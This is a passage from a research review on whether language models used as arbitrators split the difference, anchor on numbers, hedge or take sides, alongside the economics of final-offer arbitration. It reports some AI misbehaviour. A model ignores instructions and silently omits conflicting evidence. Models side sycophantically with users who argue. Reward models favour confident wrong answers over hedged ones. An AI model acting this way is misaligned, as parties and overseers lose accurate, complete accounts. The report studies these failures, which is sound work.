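For a dispute, it matters more whether the new score rises and falls with the earlier one, because that determines whether a party gains by exaggerating. Two follow-up tests on GPT-4.1, each using a single answer, gave different results. On a piece of creative writing, the average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score, and the new score began with a 4 whether the earlier one was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27, which looks much more like an offer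 weight. If a model treated demands the way GPT-4.1 treated the earlier score in the creative-writing test, mentioning a number would move the award, but inflating it would gain little.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two remedies on the summary. One was to ask GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, but this made the model more suggestible, at least on this task. The earlier scores lowered its average by 0.63 points, compared with 0.43 under the ordinary prompt. The new score also followed the size of the earlier one more closely, rising by 0.51 per point.

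The other remedy was to tell the model to disregard earlier scores. The size of the earlier score then made almost no difference, but its presence still lowered the average by 0.46. A model given this instruction could seem unaffected by exaggerated demands and still give a different award than it would if it saw no demands. Detecting that difference would require a comparison with the baseline runs, which include no demands.

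The warning worked better on a task with categories instead of scores. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages by whether they complied with a set of rules. When the prompt also contained a wrong label from a supposed earlier review, its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. When the warning was added, accuracy was 74% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label.

None of the prompts said that the earlier scores were random. A model that gives some weight to what looks like a colleague's judgment is not obviously making a mistake, just as an arbitrator may reasonably learn from the parties' offers. An experiment can show anchoring in the strict sense only if the number is plainly irrelevant.

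In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They gave Jev the sum of two dice, followed by a shoplifting case, and had it choose a sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. The average sentence was 6.34 months after a dice sum of 2 and 6.81 months after a sum of 12, though it did not rise steadily in between.

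This effect is small compared with the one in people. The test copied a 2006 experiment in which people with legal training gave an average sentence of 5.28 months when the dice showed 3 and 7.81 months when they showed 9, a difference of 2.53 months. Jev's average differed by 0.30 months between the same two numbers, about an eighth as much.

Jev's results also show how a model can produce a middling figure without any view about the case. Imperatrice and colleagues calculated each sentence by averaging the options, weighted by Jev's probabilities. A model that gave every option from 3 to 9 months the same probability would average exactly 6. Jev's confidence was very low throughout, so its averages of 6 to 7 months may partly reflect uncertainty.

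Some models are much more susceptible to anchoring than others. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) showed six small, older models a low or a high number, then measured the probability they gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. Their estimates usually moved toward the number, but by very different amounts. Asking a model for several estimates instead of one does not reliably correct the bias, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), which included a test of anchoring.

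Past awards are another source of numbers in a case file. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of earlier cases separately from their outcomes, and found that a strong earlier case made the present one look weaker, while an earlier approval made a new approval more likely. Giving a model precedents to correct its central tendency could therefore introduce new biases, and their direction would depend on which precedents it received.

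### Dividing goods between claimants

When a dispute, such as one over an inheritance, ends in a division of goods, equality is only one of several standards of fairness. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, give an example with two people and three goods. Ann (the names are added here) values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

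| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | First | 35 | 35 | Equal value |
| First | Second | 45 | 40 | Neither prefers the other's share (*envy-free*) |
| First | Second and third | 45 | 65 | The worse-off person gets as much as possible |
| First and third | Second | 80 | 40 | The highest total value |

Equality is expensive here. It leaves the second good unused and gives the pair 70 points of value between them, when 120 were available.

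Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems of this kind from a 2007 questionnaire and asked four language models for the fairest division, 100 times per problem. People had often chosen divisions that gave everyone equal value, but the models seldom did. They mostly proposed divisions that were efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing, or envy-free, meaning nobody preferred another person's share. In one problem where equality conflicted with the other standards, 32.6% of people chose the equal division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did.

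When the models could pick from a list of divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B still almost never chose it.

Their explanations suggest that this happened because the models tended to hand out the goods one at a time to whoever valued each most, which rarely produces an equal division. GPT-4o and Claude may have favoured equal divisions all along but been unable to find them. If so, the figure a model proposes is a poor guide to what it would accept as fair, and asking it to choose between options can reveal a different standard.

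Some problems included money, which could make up for unequal goods. In one of them, everyone valued the goods identically, and a fair division required giving more money to whoever had received less valuable goods. All the models except GPT-4o divided the money equally, which left the overall shares unequal. Of the results in these experiments, this was the closest to splitting the difference.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, about their own share of a treasure. Four pirates divide ten items, and the model, playing one of them, must say whether its share is acceptable or it would rather swap. The researchers matched each answer with that of one of 150 people who had faced the same question.

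The models were harder to satisfy than people. In one comparison where participants could see only their own items, people accepted 80% of the shares and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33%. When the models could see every share, they nearly always accepted envy-free divisions and rejected most others, while people were more willing to accept roughly fair ones. The models also took more than 80% of the available swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. The standard again depended on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly compared it with a fair proportion or with the other shares, but when asked about swapping, they mostly considered their own gain.

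A party with a stake judges differently from a neutral third party, so we cannot infer from this result how GPT-5.6-Terra would divide the treasure among others. The claimants also made no demands in either study. The results are evidence against the idea that models always choose equal shares, but they cannot show whether a model would give more to a claimant who asked for more.

### Damages, and the missing experiment

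*How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on actual awards. It collected 14,575 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and tested how well different systems could predict the sum awarded for suffering and humiliation. The court can award this money when a state has violated someone's rights, and no formula fixes the amount. The systems received the facts, the rights violated and details such as the country and year, but not the applicant's claim, the government's reply on compensation or the court's reasoning about the award.

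Language models did badly under these conditions. Someone who guessed the same typical award in every case would have been wrong by about €11,000 on average. The best system, a conventional statistical model, was wrong by €9,900. GPT-5.4 was wrong by €25,400 with a plain prompt and by €16,300 with step-by-step guidance.

About a third of the test cases ended with no award, but the language models often predicted one. This resembles the clock scores, where models avoided the bottom of the scale, but here the models did not have the passages explaining why the court awarded nothing. Other predictions were far too high to be compromises. In a case with 195 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1.5 million, apparently by multiplying a sum per person, when the court had awarded €7,500 in total.

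Pu and colleagues then gave two AI agents the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning on compensation. The average error fell from €18,200 to €8,800 for one agent and from €16,600 to €8,800 for the other. They warn that a claim can serve as an anchor or a practical ceiling on the award. But they supplied the claims and the reasoning at the same time, and the reasoning often reveals that the award is zero, so the improvement may come mostly from the reasoning.

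Even if the claims did improve the agents' predictions, the agents could still be biased, because the judges themselves may drift toward what applicants ask for.

No published study appears to have shown a language model both sides' demands, changed them while keeping the facts fixed, and measured the award. It is therefore unknown whether models have a compromise bias in disputes, or how large it is. The experiments with judge models make some pull toward the demands plausible, but they are a poor guide to its size. A model might discount a demand more heavily than an earlier score because the demand openly comes from an interested party, or it might find the demand more persuasive because it comes with arguments.

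The human rights judgments would be a practical source of cases for the offer-weight test, as long as the case files left out the court's reasoning.

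## When a language model must choose between two sides

Many decisions in a dispute require choosing a side rather than setting an amount. A final-offer arbitrator picks one offer, a consumer panel upholds or rejects a claim, and an adviser says which side has the stronger case. A language model cannot split the difference on a yes-or-no question, but it can hedge, refuse to answer, or write so evenly that readers struggle to tell which side it favors.

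### Balanced wording, midpoint outcomes and even records

People call a decision-maker "balanced" for different reasons. Suppose ten customers each claim $1,000 from the same company. The evidence fully supports six claims and gives no support to the other four.

One model discusses both sides of every case at length and then rejects all ten claims, so its decisions are completely one-sided despite its balanced wording. Another model awards every customer $500, the midpoint, and is wrong in all ten cases. A third upholds five claims and rejects five, but it may have chosen badly. If it upheld the four worthless claims and only one of the six good ones, it decided nine of the ten cases wrongly.

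The wage experiments measured compromise bias by the outcome. Balanced wording is weak evidence of whether a model has this bias, and so is a record of ruling equally often for each side. Most studies of neutrality in language models therefore provide little evidence about compromise bias, because they examine what the models write about public controversies, and few examine verdicts in disputes.

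### Two opposed roles in one prompt

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposed roles, with equal authority and no rule for settling conflicts between them. One pair was a buyer who wants the lowest possible price and a seller who wants the highest. The models answered 20 questions for each of eight pairs, ten slanted toward each role.

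Another language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, then classified the answers by form. It labelled 45% as taking one side, 30% as blending the two roles into a single compromise and 23% as answering for each role separately. In about 2%, the answering model refused or asked which role to follow.

DeepSeek also gave each answer a stance score from −2 (wholly in the buyer's interest) to +2 (wholly in the seller's). When Lee and colleagues assigned only one role at a time, the average scores for the roles in a pair were 2.6 to 3.8 points apart, out of a possible 4, so the scale does separate the two roles.

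Scoring each answer's stance separately from its form showed whether apparent compromises were in the middle. Of 4,348 apparent compromises, 35% leaned to one side.

| Roles (first / second) | Compromises | At the midpoint | Leaned to first | Leaned to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer / seller | 136 | 30% | 62% | 7% |
| Duty-based / outcome-based ethics | 282 | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| Quantitative / plain language | 954 | 53% | 2% | 45% |
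| Helpful / cautious | 752 | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| Affirming / challenging | 637 | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Risk-seeking / risk-averse | 660 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Conservative / progressive | 493 | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| Introvert / extravert | 434 | 76% | 12% | 12% |

Of these pairs, the buyer and seller most resemble the parties in a dispute over money, and they produced the fewest compromises. For this pair, 48% of all answers took the buyer's side and 14% took the seller's. Most of the compromises also leaned toward the buyer.

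The instructions may explain part of this. The seller's instructions were to play down flaws and resist disclosing problems unless pressed, which conflicts with the honesty that developers try to train into models. The buyer's instructions required no concealment. This explanation is a guess, since Lee and colleagues did not test other versions of the two roles.

The order of the roles also mattered more for the buyer and seller than for any other pair. The average stance was −0.99 when the prompt put the buyer first and −0.17 when it put the seller first. Across all eight pairs, reversing the order moved the stance by only about 0.1 on average. A test that pools many kinds of conflict could therefore miss a strong position bias in conflicts between buyers and sellers.

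The wording of the prompt greatly changed the form of the answers. One prompt said "you are both" a buyer and a seller, another introduced each role in turn, and a third ran the two descriptions together without naming the roles. Lee and colleagues measured how much the mix of answer types differed between prompts, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference averaged 0.283 between these three prompts, compared with 0.032 between paraphrases of the first.

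Prompts that introduced the roles one at a time produced more answers that dealt with each side separately, while prompts that ran the roles together produced more one-sided answers. The average stance changed much less, so a designer who rewrites a prompt to get answers that address both sides might get text that looks fairer but leans as far to one side as before.

The 35% figure depends on which model labels the answers. When GLM-5.2 labelled them, the mix of one-sided answers and compromises was almost the same, but it classified 54% of the compromises as off the midpoint. These leanings are also hard to call errors, because no facts determined a right answer. And the models answered in the first person as the parties, which is closer to advising both sides than to arbitrating between them.

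### Taking a side without saying so

When Lee and colleagues asked the models directly whether the two roles were compatible, 72% of the answers acknowledged a conflict. In the ordinary tasks, only 22% openly acknowledged one. Another 36% mentioned some tension, and 42% showed no sign of it.

Models can likewise fail to mention conflicting evidence. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, questions, each with two contradictory documents. In one example, the first document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the second to 1989. They instructed the model to describe any disagreement before answering, but it replied only that the game came out in 1989. Of 1,500 answers to prompts of this kind, only 35.3% mentioned the conflict.

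Assefa and Cho then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that predicted almost perfectly which document an answer would follow, and they could change the choice by altering that pattern. Normally about half the answers followed the second document. Pushing the pattern one way raised the share to 75%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 32%.

Whether the model mentioned the conflict depended on a different pattern, at a later stage of processing. Strengthening that pattern helped only in part, and the most effective intervention produced a mention in 46 of the 109 cases where the model had not disclosed the conflict despite instructions to do so. In this model, choosing a source and disclosing the conflict seem to be largely separate. The model is too small to be a good guide to how often a large one would fail to mention a conflict.

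This kind of omission would be easy to miss in an arbitration, because a draft award might rely on one expert's report as if nobody had contradicted it and still read well. The arbitrators in Bloom's experiment also gave good reasons that left out what had influenced their awards. The parties never see the model's draft in the American Arbitration Association's system, so the human arbitrator would have to notice the omission.

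### Ninety-nine consumer claims

The best evidence on verdicts in real disputes comes from Kleros, a service in which randomly selected members of an online community decide cases as jurors. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends Kleros some of its customers' complaints about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports how language models decided 99 of these claims under the same rules as the human jurors.

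ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The article describes Claude's total as closer to that of the human jurors, but does not give the jurors' total.

The researchers then ran the same 99 claims through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, which reached the same verdict in 88 of them. Of the 11 verdicts that changed, ten moved to the company and one to the consumer, leaving consumers with five wins. If the changes were only noise, verdicts should have moved in each direction about equally often, and a split of at least ten to one in either direction would occur about once in 85 tries.

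The article attributes the change to the *burden of proof*, the rule that decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022, pointing out that Lemon had produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the charge. Opus 4.7 treated the missing evidence as a strong sign of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim and had failed to do so.

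A lawyer could defend either ruling. But a strict burden of proof does the opposite of splitting the difference, because it gives one side a complete win when the evidence leaves doubt. When the company holds most of the records, as a payment firm usually does, the consumer will often be the one who cannot prove the point.

The same habit may have favoured the defendant in a mock trial at the University of North Carolina (UNC). According to UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok unanimously acquitted a teenager of robbery, although the judge in the real case had convicted. The prosecution carries the burden of proof in a criminal trial, so strictness about proof helps the defendant. One case cannot establish a pattern, and the three votes were not independent because the models deliberated together.

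The Kleros test has a conflict of interest. The article's authors are Federico Ast, who founded and runs Kleros; William George, its director of research; and Robert Dean, a member of its supervisory board. They recommend large panels of models, a remedy that resembles the service Kleros already provides. In their favour, they have published the data.

The bigger limitation is that nobody independently established who deserved to win each claim. Lemon might have been right in 95% of them or in 70%, so the test shows that the models differ but not which was fairest.

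Swapping the parties and keeping everything else the same is a better way to test whether a model favors one side than counting wins, which can't settle the question. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does something similar for international conflicts by comparing paired answers about the two countries involved. A refusal counts as unequal treatment only if the model refuses to answer about one country but not the other.

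The same idea could distinguish between two explanations of the Kleros results, though no one appears to have published such a test. A researcher could rewrite the files so that the company brings the claim and the consumer defends it, keeping the evidence equally strong. If the claimants still lose, the model is applying a strict burden of proof to everyone, whereas if they now win, it favours companies.

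### Neutral in an essay, decided in a verdict

A model's neutrality in conversation is a poor guide to how it will behave as a judge. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They tested five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked the questions directly, the models often answered that the matter was debatable. When asked to compare two short answers, one for each side, the same models usually picked a winner, although they could declare a tie.

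The first of these results depended on how the question was asked. In early trials that did not offer a neutral option, GPT-4o often picked one of the two sides.

The second result might mean only that the models preferred better-written answers, without favouring their conclusions, since the judging prompts asked about qualities such as relevance and depth. But Radharapu and colleagues also had models judge debates, and the share of ties depended mainly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models were debating. This suggests decisiveness is partly a trait of the judge. A final-offer arbitrator also chooses between two texts, so the judging results are more relevant to that job than the neutral conversation.

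Newer models differ widely in how much they hedge. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models for essays, speeches and other texts on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's 2026 election. On each of 77 proposals, at least half of the texts GPT wrote from prompts meant to be neutral were balanced or noncommittal. The number of such proposals was 43 for Gemini, 31 for Claude, 22 for Mistral, 11 for DeepSeek and 9 for Grok.

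Whenever most of a model's texts took the same side on a proposal, they supported it. The prompts may have encouraged this, since the paper's example of a "neutral" prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is close to asking for an argument in favour. This makes it more striking that GPT tended to answer such requests with balanced text. A user could easily override this default. When Bruinsma and colleagues explicitly asked for a text for or against a proposal, GPT complied 83% and 98% of the time, respectively. Across all six models, the rate of outright refusals was 0.9%.

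The study also shows that an average near the middle can hide one-sided texts. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok's average was −0.46 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), which looks like mild opposition. But of its 74 scored texts, 20 argued purely against, 11 argued purely in favour, and only 25 were neutral.

Preference training seems to produce much of the balanced text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Given the opening words "Medicare for All would", the raw version continued that it would be a disaster for the American people, while the trained version described the policy neutrally. Even on how best to cook a steak, the trained version began by calling it a matter of personal preference, whereas the raw version recommended searing it.

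Tam could still find a direction inside the trained model that separated Republican from Democratic language. But over 84 prompts, the trained version's scores along that direction spanned less than a quarter of the raw version's range. Strengthening individual partisan features changed the raw version's text but left the trained version's text balanced. In earlier work, however, pushing along the whole partisan direction had reversed the trained version's stance. Tam concludes that training disconnected the partisan knowledge from the output without removing it. Tam studied only one small model, and other developers' training may work differently.

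Tam also suggests that questionnaires show a political lean in models because they leave no room for a balanced answer. She bases this on other people's studies and did not give her own model a questionnaire. Studies that force a choice support part of her argument. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) repeatedly made models choose between two positions on American controversies. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time.

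On other issues, the answers split evenly without reflecting a settled view. Asked whether to take down historic statues, Claude 3.5 Haiku always took a side, but it chose each side half the time. It supported removal every time when it was given only arguments for removal, and opposed it 97% of the time when it was given only arguments against. A 50–50 record of this kind is no better than a coin toss for a party with only one case.

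Claude Opus 4 often declined to choose, and on gun control it refused 83.3% of the time. The refusals disappeared when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. Since the file in a dispute always contains arguments, a model that avoids political questions in conversation may well give a verdict in arbitration.

Those arguments can also change a model's answer drastically. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When a single argument in favour was added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. Models also tend to side with whoever is arguing with them, which is a form of sycophancy. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) found this in a median of 79% of debates, compared with 50% when users asked for an opinion directly.

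The lean that a forced choice reveals may not carry over to other decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss election questionnaire, then had leading models vote yes or no on 48 real Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most agreed more with the centre and centre-right on the referendums. Mistral's votes were consistent across Switzerland's four national languages only 50% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote in 98% of cases in the study's main condition, which gave models a short summary in German.

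Grok voted yes on three of the 48 proposals. It rejected 91% of those where a yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where a yes was the conservative vote. Its record was almost even between left and right but heavily favored the status quo over change. In a claim for money, the status quo is usually that the respondent keeps the money, so a model with this voting pattern could treat consumers and companies alike and still reject nearly every claim.

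### Does training reward hedging?

Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If balanced or cautious answers score well, the assistant will learn to produce them.

Evidence suggests, however, that reward models penalize expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with hedges such as "perhaps" an average of −1.86. Human raters had also marked hedging down. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the right answer contained an expression of uncertainty, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

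An answer can be vague, full of general statements, without admitting any doubt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) made answers vaguer and compared preference models' choices with people's. They differed in more than half of the cases, so training could reward vagueness that people would not choose.

A developer may also want balance on some questions and ask for it directly. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets out standards of political neutrality based on interviews with senior experts. Under these standards, a model should answer a question about what *should* happen with a balanced presentation that does not steer the reader, but it should argue one side when asked to, and refusing counts as a failure of neutrality. If a developer scored training answers by standards like these, the model would learn to balance its text on questions of value and to take a side on request,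 which is roughly how GPT behaved in the Swedish study.

Training of this kind doesn't necessarily make a model hedge about facts. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested how three small models responded when users expressed doubt about climate change, vaccines and evolution. None of them began presenting settled science as one view among several. When users expressed strong doubt about climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus. But its rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened slightly under the same pressure, and its statements of basic facts also weakened over five turns of growing scepticism about climate.

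Some questions in disputes are factual, such as whether a customer authorised a transfer. Others are largely about what ought to happen, such as what raise would be fair for police officers. If models have learned to balance their answers mainly on the second kind of question, they should hedge more in interest arbitration than in consumer claims. No published study appears to have compared the two.

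## How final-offer arbitration changes what the parties ask for

An arbitrator's habits affect a dispute before the hearing, because the parties choose their offers with those habits in mind. Economists have worked out what two strategic parties would ask for under different arbitration rules. The results depend heavily on what the parties know about the arbitrator and on their attitudes to risk.

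### Why splitting the difference invites exaggeration

When an arbitrator always awards the midpoint, each side gains half a point for every point more extreme it makes its offer. If both sides make their offers two points more extreme, the award doesn't change, but if only one side does, the other loses a point. There is therefore no *equilibrium*, a pair of offers where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

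An arbitrator who gives some weight to the facts slows the escalation of demands but doesn't end it. In Bazerman and Farber's 25-case experiment, the average weight on the parties' offers was 0.35. At that weight, an extra point of demand still raises the award by 0.175 points.

Armstrong (2004), in *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*, proved that cautious parties would not moderate their demands as long as the arbitrator gives the offers a fixed weight. A higher demand then raises the award whatever the arbitrator thinks of the facts, so exaggerating carries no risk.

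Bazerman and Farber's formula gives the offers less weight as they move apart. This makes extreme demands pointless only if the other side's offer stays fixed. Armstrong shows that when both sides can move, this formula has no equilibrium either, at least for *risk-neutral* parties, who care only about the average award. Once the offers are equally far from the award that the facts support, each side gains by making its offer slightly more extreme.

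As the offers move apart, the gain from demanding more soon becomes so small that a little embarrassment at making an absurd demand would outweigh it. With Bazerman and Farber's numbers, an extra point of demand adds about 0.09 points to the award when the offers are ten points apart, and about 0.02 when they are twenty apart.

In practice, parties limit how extreme their offers are. Bazerman and Farber (1987), in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, take this as evidence that arbitrators don't simply split the difference, and suggest that they discount or disregard unreasonable offers.

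### The equilibrium under final offers

Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, independently worked out what happens when the arbitrator must pick one offer. In the simplest version, two risk-neutral parties dispute a single number and submit their offers at the same time. The arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to the appropriate award. The parties don't know that award, but they assume the same probability distribution for it.

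Let *e* be management's offer, *u* the union's and *M* their midpoint. Management wins if the appropriate award is below *M*. If F(M) is the probability of that, then

average award = e × F(M) + u × [1 − F(M)]

Suppose the union raises its demand by a very small amount *d*. Whenever it wins, it gets *d* more, so the average gain is d × [1 − F(M)].

The higher demand also moves the midpoint up by d/2, so the union now loses the cases in which the appropriate award lies between the old and new midpoints. The probability of such a case is f(M) × d/2, where f(M) is the density of the distribution at the midpoint (how thickly the likely awards cluster there). Each of these cases costs the union the whole gap, u − e.

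At the union's best offer, the gain equals the loss:

1 − F(M) = ½ × (u − e) × f(M)

Management's calculation is the mirror image:

F(M) = ½ × (u − e) × f(M)

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(M) must equal ½. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median of the distribution, and each side wins half the time. Putting ½ back into either equation gives the gap:

u − e = 1 / f(M)

For a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the density at the median is 1/(s√(2π)). The gap is then s√(2π), or about 2.5 standard deviations, and the offers are

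m + s√(π/2) and m − s√(π/2)

or about 1.25 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

If the parties expect an appropriate award of 5% with a standard deviation of one point, the union asks for 6.25% and management offers 3.75%. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, the offers are 5.25% and 4.75%.

The equations show only that a party would not gain by changing its offer slightly. For the normal distribution, Gibbons proved that a large change would not help either. Other distributions need a separate check, and some may have no equilibrium of this simple kind.

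The next table shows the union's choices when management offers 3.75% and the standard deviation is one point.

| Union's demand | Chance that the union wins | Average award under final offers | Award if the arbitrator splits the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 69% | 4.79% | 4.50% |
| 6.25% | 50% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 7.25% | 31% | 4.83% | 5.50% |
| 8.25% | 16% | 4.46% | 6.00% |
| 10.25% | 2% | 3.90% | 7.00% |

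Under final offers, a demand above 6.25% lowers the average award, while an arbitrator who splits the difference rewards every increase.

Some parties still ask for too much. *Final-Offer Arbitration*, a student paper by Trainor, gives the example of tax disputes between the United States and Canada, in which a panel must choose one country's figure. Canada lost three times between 2010 and 2012, and tax experts from both countries blamed its excessive claims. The losses alone would not prove that, because a side that makes the best possible offer each time still has a one-in-eight chance of losing three cases in a row.

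### Why the offers stay apart

Stevens hoped that the fear of losing would bring the offers together. It does so only partly, because the most a party can lose is the gap between the offers, and the fear weakens as that gap narrows.

Suppose both sides offer 5%, and the standard deviation is still one point. If the union now asks for 5.5%, it wins 40% of the time and otherwise still gets 5%, so it averages 5.2% and risks nothing. As the offers move apart, the union has more to lose, and once they are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, it has no reason to ask for more.

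Brams and Merrill found that for most common distributions the offers stay at least two standard deviations apart. They concluded that final-offer arbitration may not bring the parties together at the median award.

Armstrong treats final-offer arbitration and splitting the difference as ends of one scale. The award is a weighted average of the two offers, and the arbitrator gives a share *x* of the weight to whichever offer is closer to the appropriate award. For risk-neutral parties, the gap between the offers is then 1/[(2x − 1) × f(M)]. At x = 1, the rule is final-offer arbitration. At x = ½, the arbitrator splits the difference and the gap is infinite. If the arbitrator gives 70% of the weight to the closer offer, the offers are 2.5 times as far apart as under final-offer arbitration. Armstrong suggests that real conventional arbitrators may already give more weight to the more reasonable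 offer. If so, conventional arbitration discourages exaggeration better than the splitting model implies.

A different rule can make the two offers converge completely. In *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (1986), Brams and Merrill proposed that the arbitrator choose the closer offer if her own figure lies between the two, and impose her own figure if it lies outside them. A higher demand then gains the union nothing when the arbitrator's figure is higher still, but it continues to lose cases where her figure is near the midpoint of the offers. If the parties are risk-neutral and the distribution of the arbitrator's figure is symmetric and single-peaked, both offers move to the median. According to Armstrong, this and similar proposals do not seem to have been used.

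With several issues in dispute, the parties' equilibrium offers depend on whether the arbitrator chooses a whole package or decides issue by issue. Stevens feared that packages would lead to unworkable awards, but Powers (2018) argues in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* that they make the parties more reasonable. If the appropriate awards on two issues each have a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of 0.5, Powers's formulas give offers 1.25 points from the mean on each issue when the arbitrator decides them separately, and 1.09 points when she chooses a package. The result assumes that both parties value the issues in the same money terms, so it is of little use for a dispute where one side cares mainly about wages and the other about working hours.

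### Why the more cautious side wins more often

A *risk-averse* party prefers a guaranteed 5% to an even chance of 4% or 6%. In final-offer arbitration, such a party will give up part of its demand for a better chance of winning. Farber showed that the more risk-averse side makes the more moderate offer and that the arbitrator chooses that offer more often.

In Armstrong's example, the parties expect the appropriate pay adjustment to be zero, with a standard deviation of $100. He measured each side's tolerance for risk on a scale where lower numbers mean more caution. A party with a tolerance of 100 would pay about $12 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $50, while one with a tolerance of 200 would pay about $6. The first row below comes from the formula for risk-neutral parties.

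| Risk tolerance | Management offers | Union asks for | Settlements both prefer to arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both risk-neutral | −$125 | $125 | $0 only |
| Both 200 | −$81 | $81 | −$16 to $16 |
| Both 100 | −$63 | $63 | −$19 to $19 |
| Management 200, union 100 | −$97 | $45 | −$36 to $0 |

In the last row, the union asks for less than it would against equally cautious management, and management asks for more than it would against an equally bold union. Management can do this because it knows the union is anxious to avoid losing. The midpoint of the offers is −$26, so the union wins about 60% of the time.

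A party can win more often and still do worse. Here the union loses more from its smaller demand than it gains from its higher success rate, and the average award is about $11 below zero. Kong and colleagues found the opposite in simulations based on New Jersey police and fire disputes, where the union's caution raised its average award in arbitration. In their model the arbitrator learns from the offers and knows that the union is cautious, so she does not take a modest demand as a sign of a weak case.

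Caution costs the union more in negotiations. A cautious union will accept a worse settlement to avoid the hearing, so the contract zone shifts toward management, as the last row shows. When Kong and colleagues counted negotiated settlements along with awards, the union's risk aversion lowered the expected raise by 0.3 percentage points a year.

Unions have a plausible reason to be the more cautious side. Farber and Katz (1977), in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, point out that wages are the main income of a union's members but only one expense among many for a town. An elected employer might even enjoy the gamble, since it could take credit for a low award and blame the arbitrator for a high one.

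The New Jersey record fits this account. Unions won 63% of 586 final-offer cases between 1978 and 1995. Unions that asked for unusually high raises given the town's circumstances lost more often, as did employers that made unusually low offers. But Kong and colleagues estimated the parties' attitudes to risk from how often each side won, so the win rate is not independent evidence that caution explains the unions' success. Unions could also have won more often because they were better at guessing what arbitrators wanted.

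### What uncertainty does to offers and settlements

The more uncertain the parties are about which award the arbitrator would favor, the further apart their final offers are. If the likely awards are spread over a wide range, a more extreme offer only slightly lowers a side's chance of winning, so each side has reason to ask for more.

The same uncertainty gives cautious parties a reason to settle. For parties who expect the same average award, Farber and Katz derived a simple formula for the width of the contract zone:

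contract zone = ½ × s² × (management's risk aversion + the union's risk aversion)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the award. Each party's share of the sum is the amount it would give up to avoid the gamble. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the zone. If both parties are risk-neutral, uncertainty creates no zone, and only the cost of the hearing gives them a reason to settle. A party that enjoys risk has negative risk aversion, and if this outweighs the other party's positive risk aversion, the parties would rather gamble than settle.

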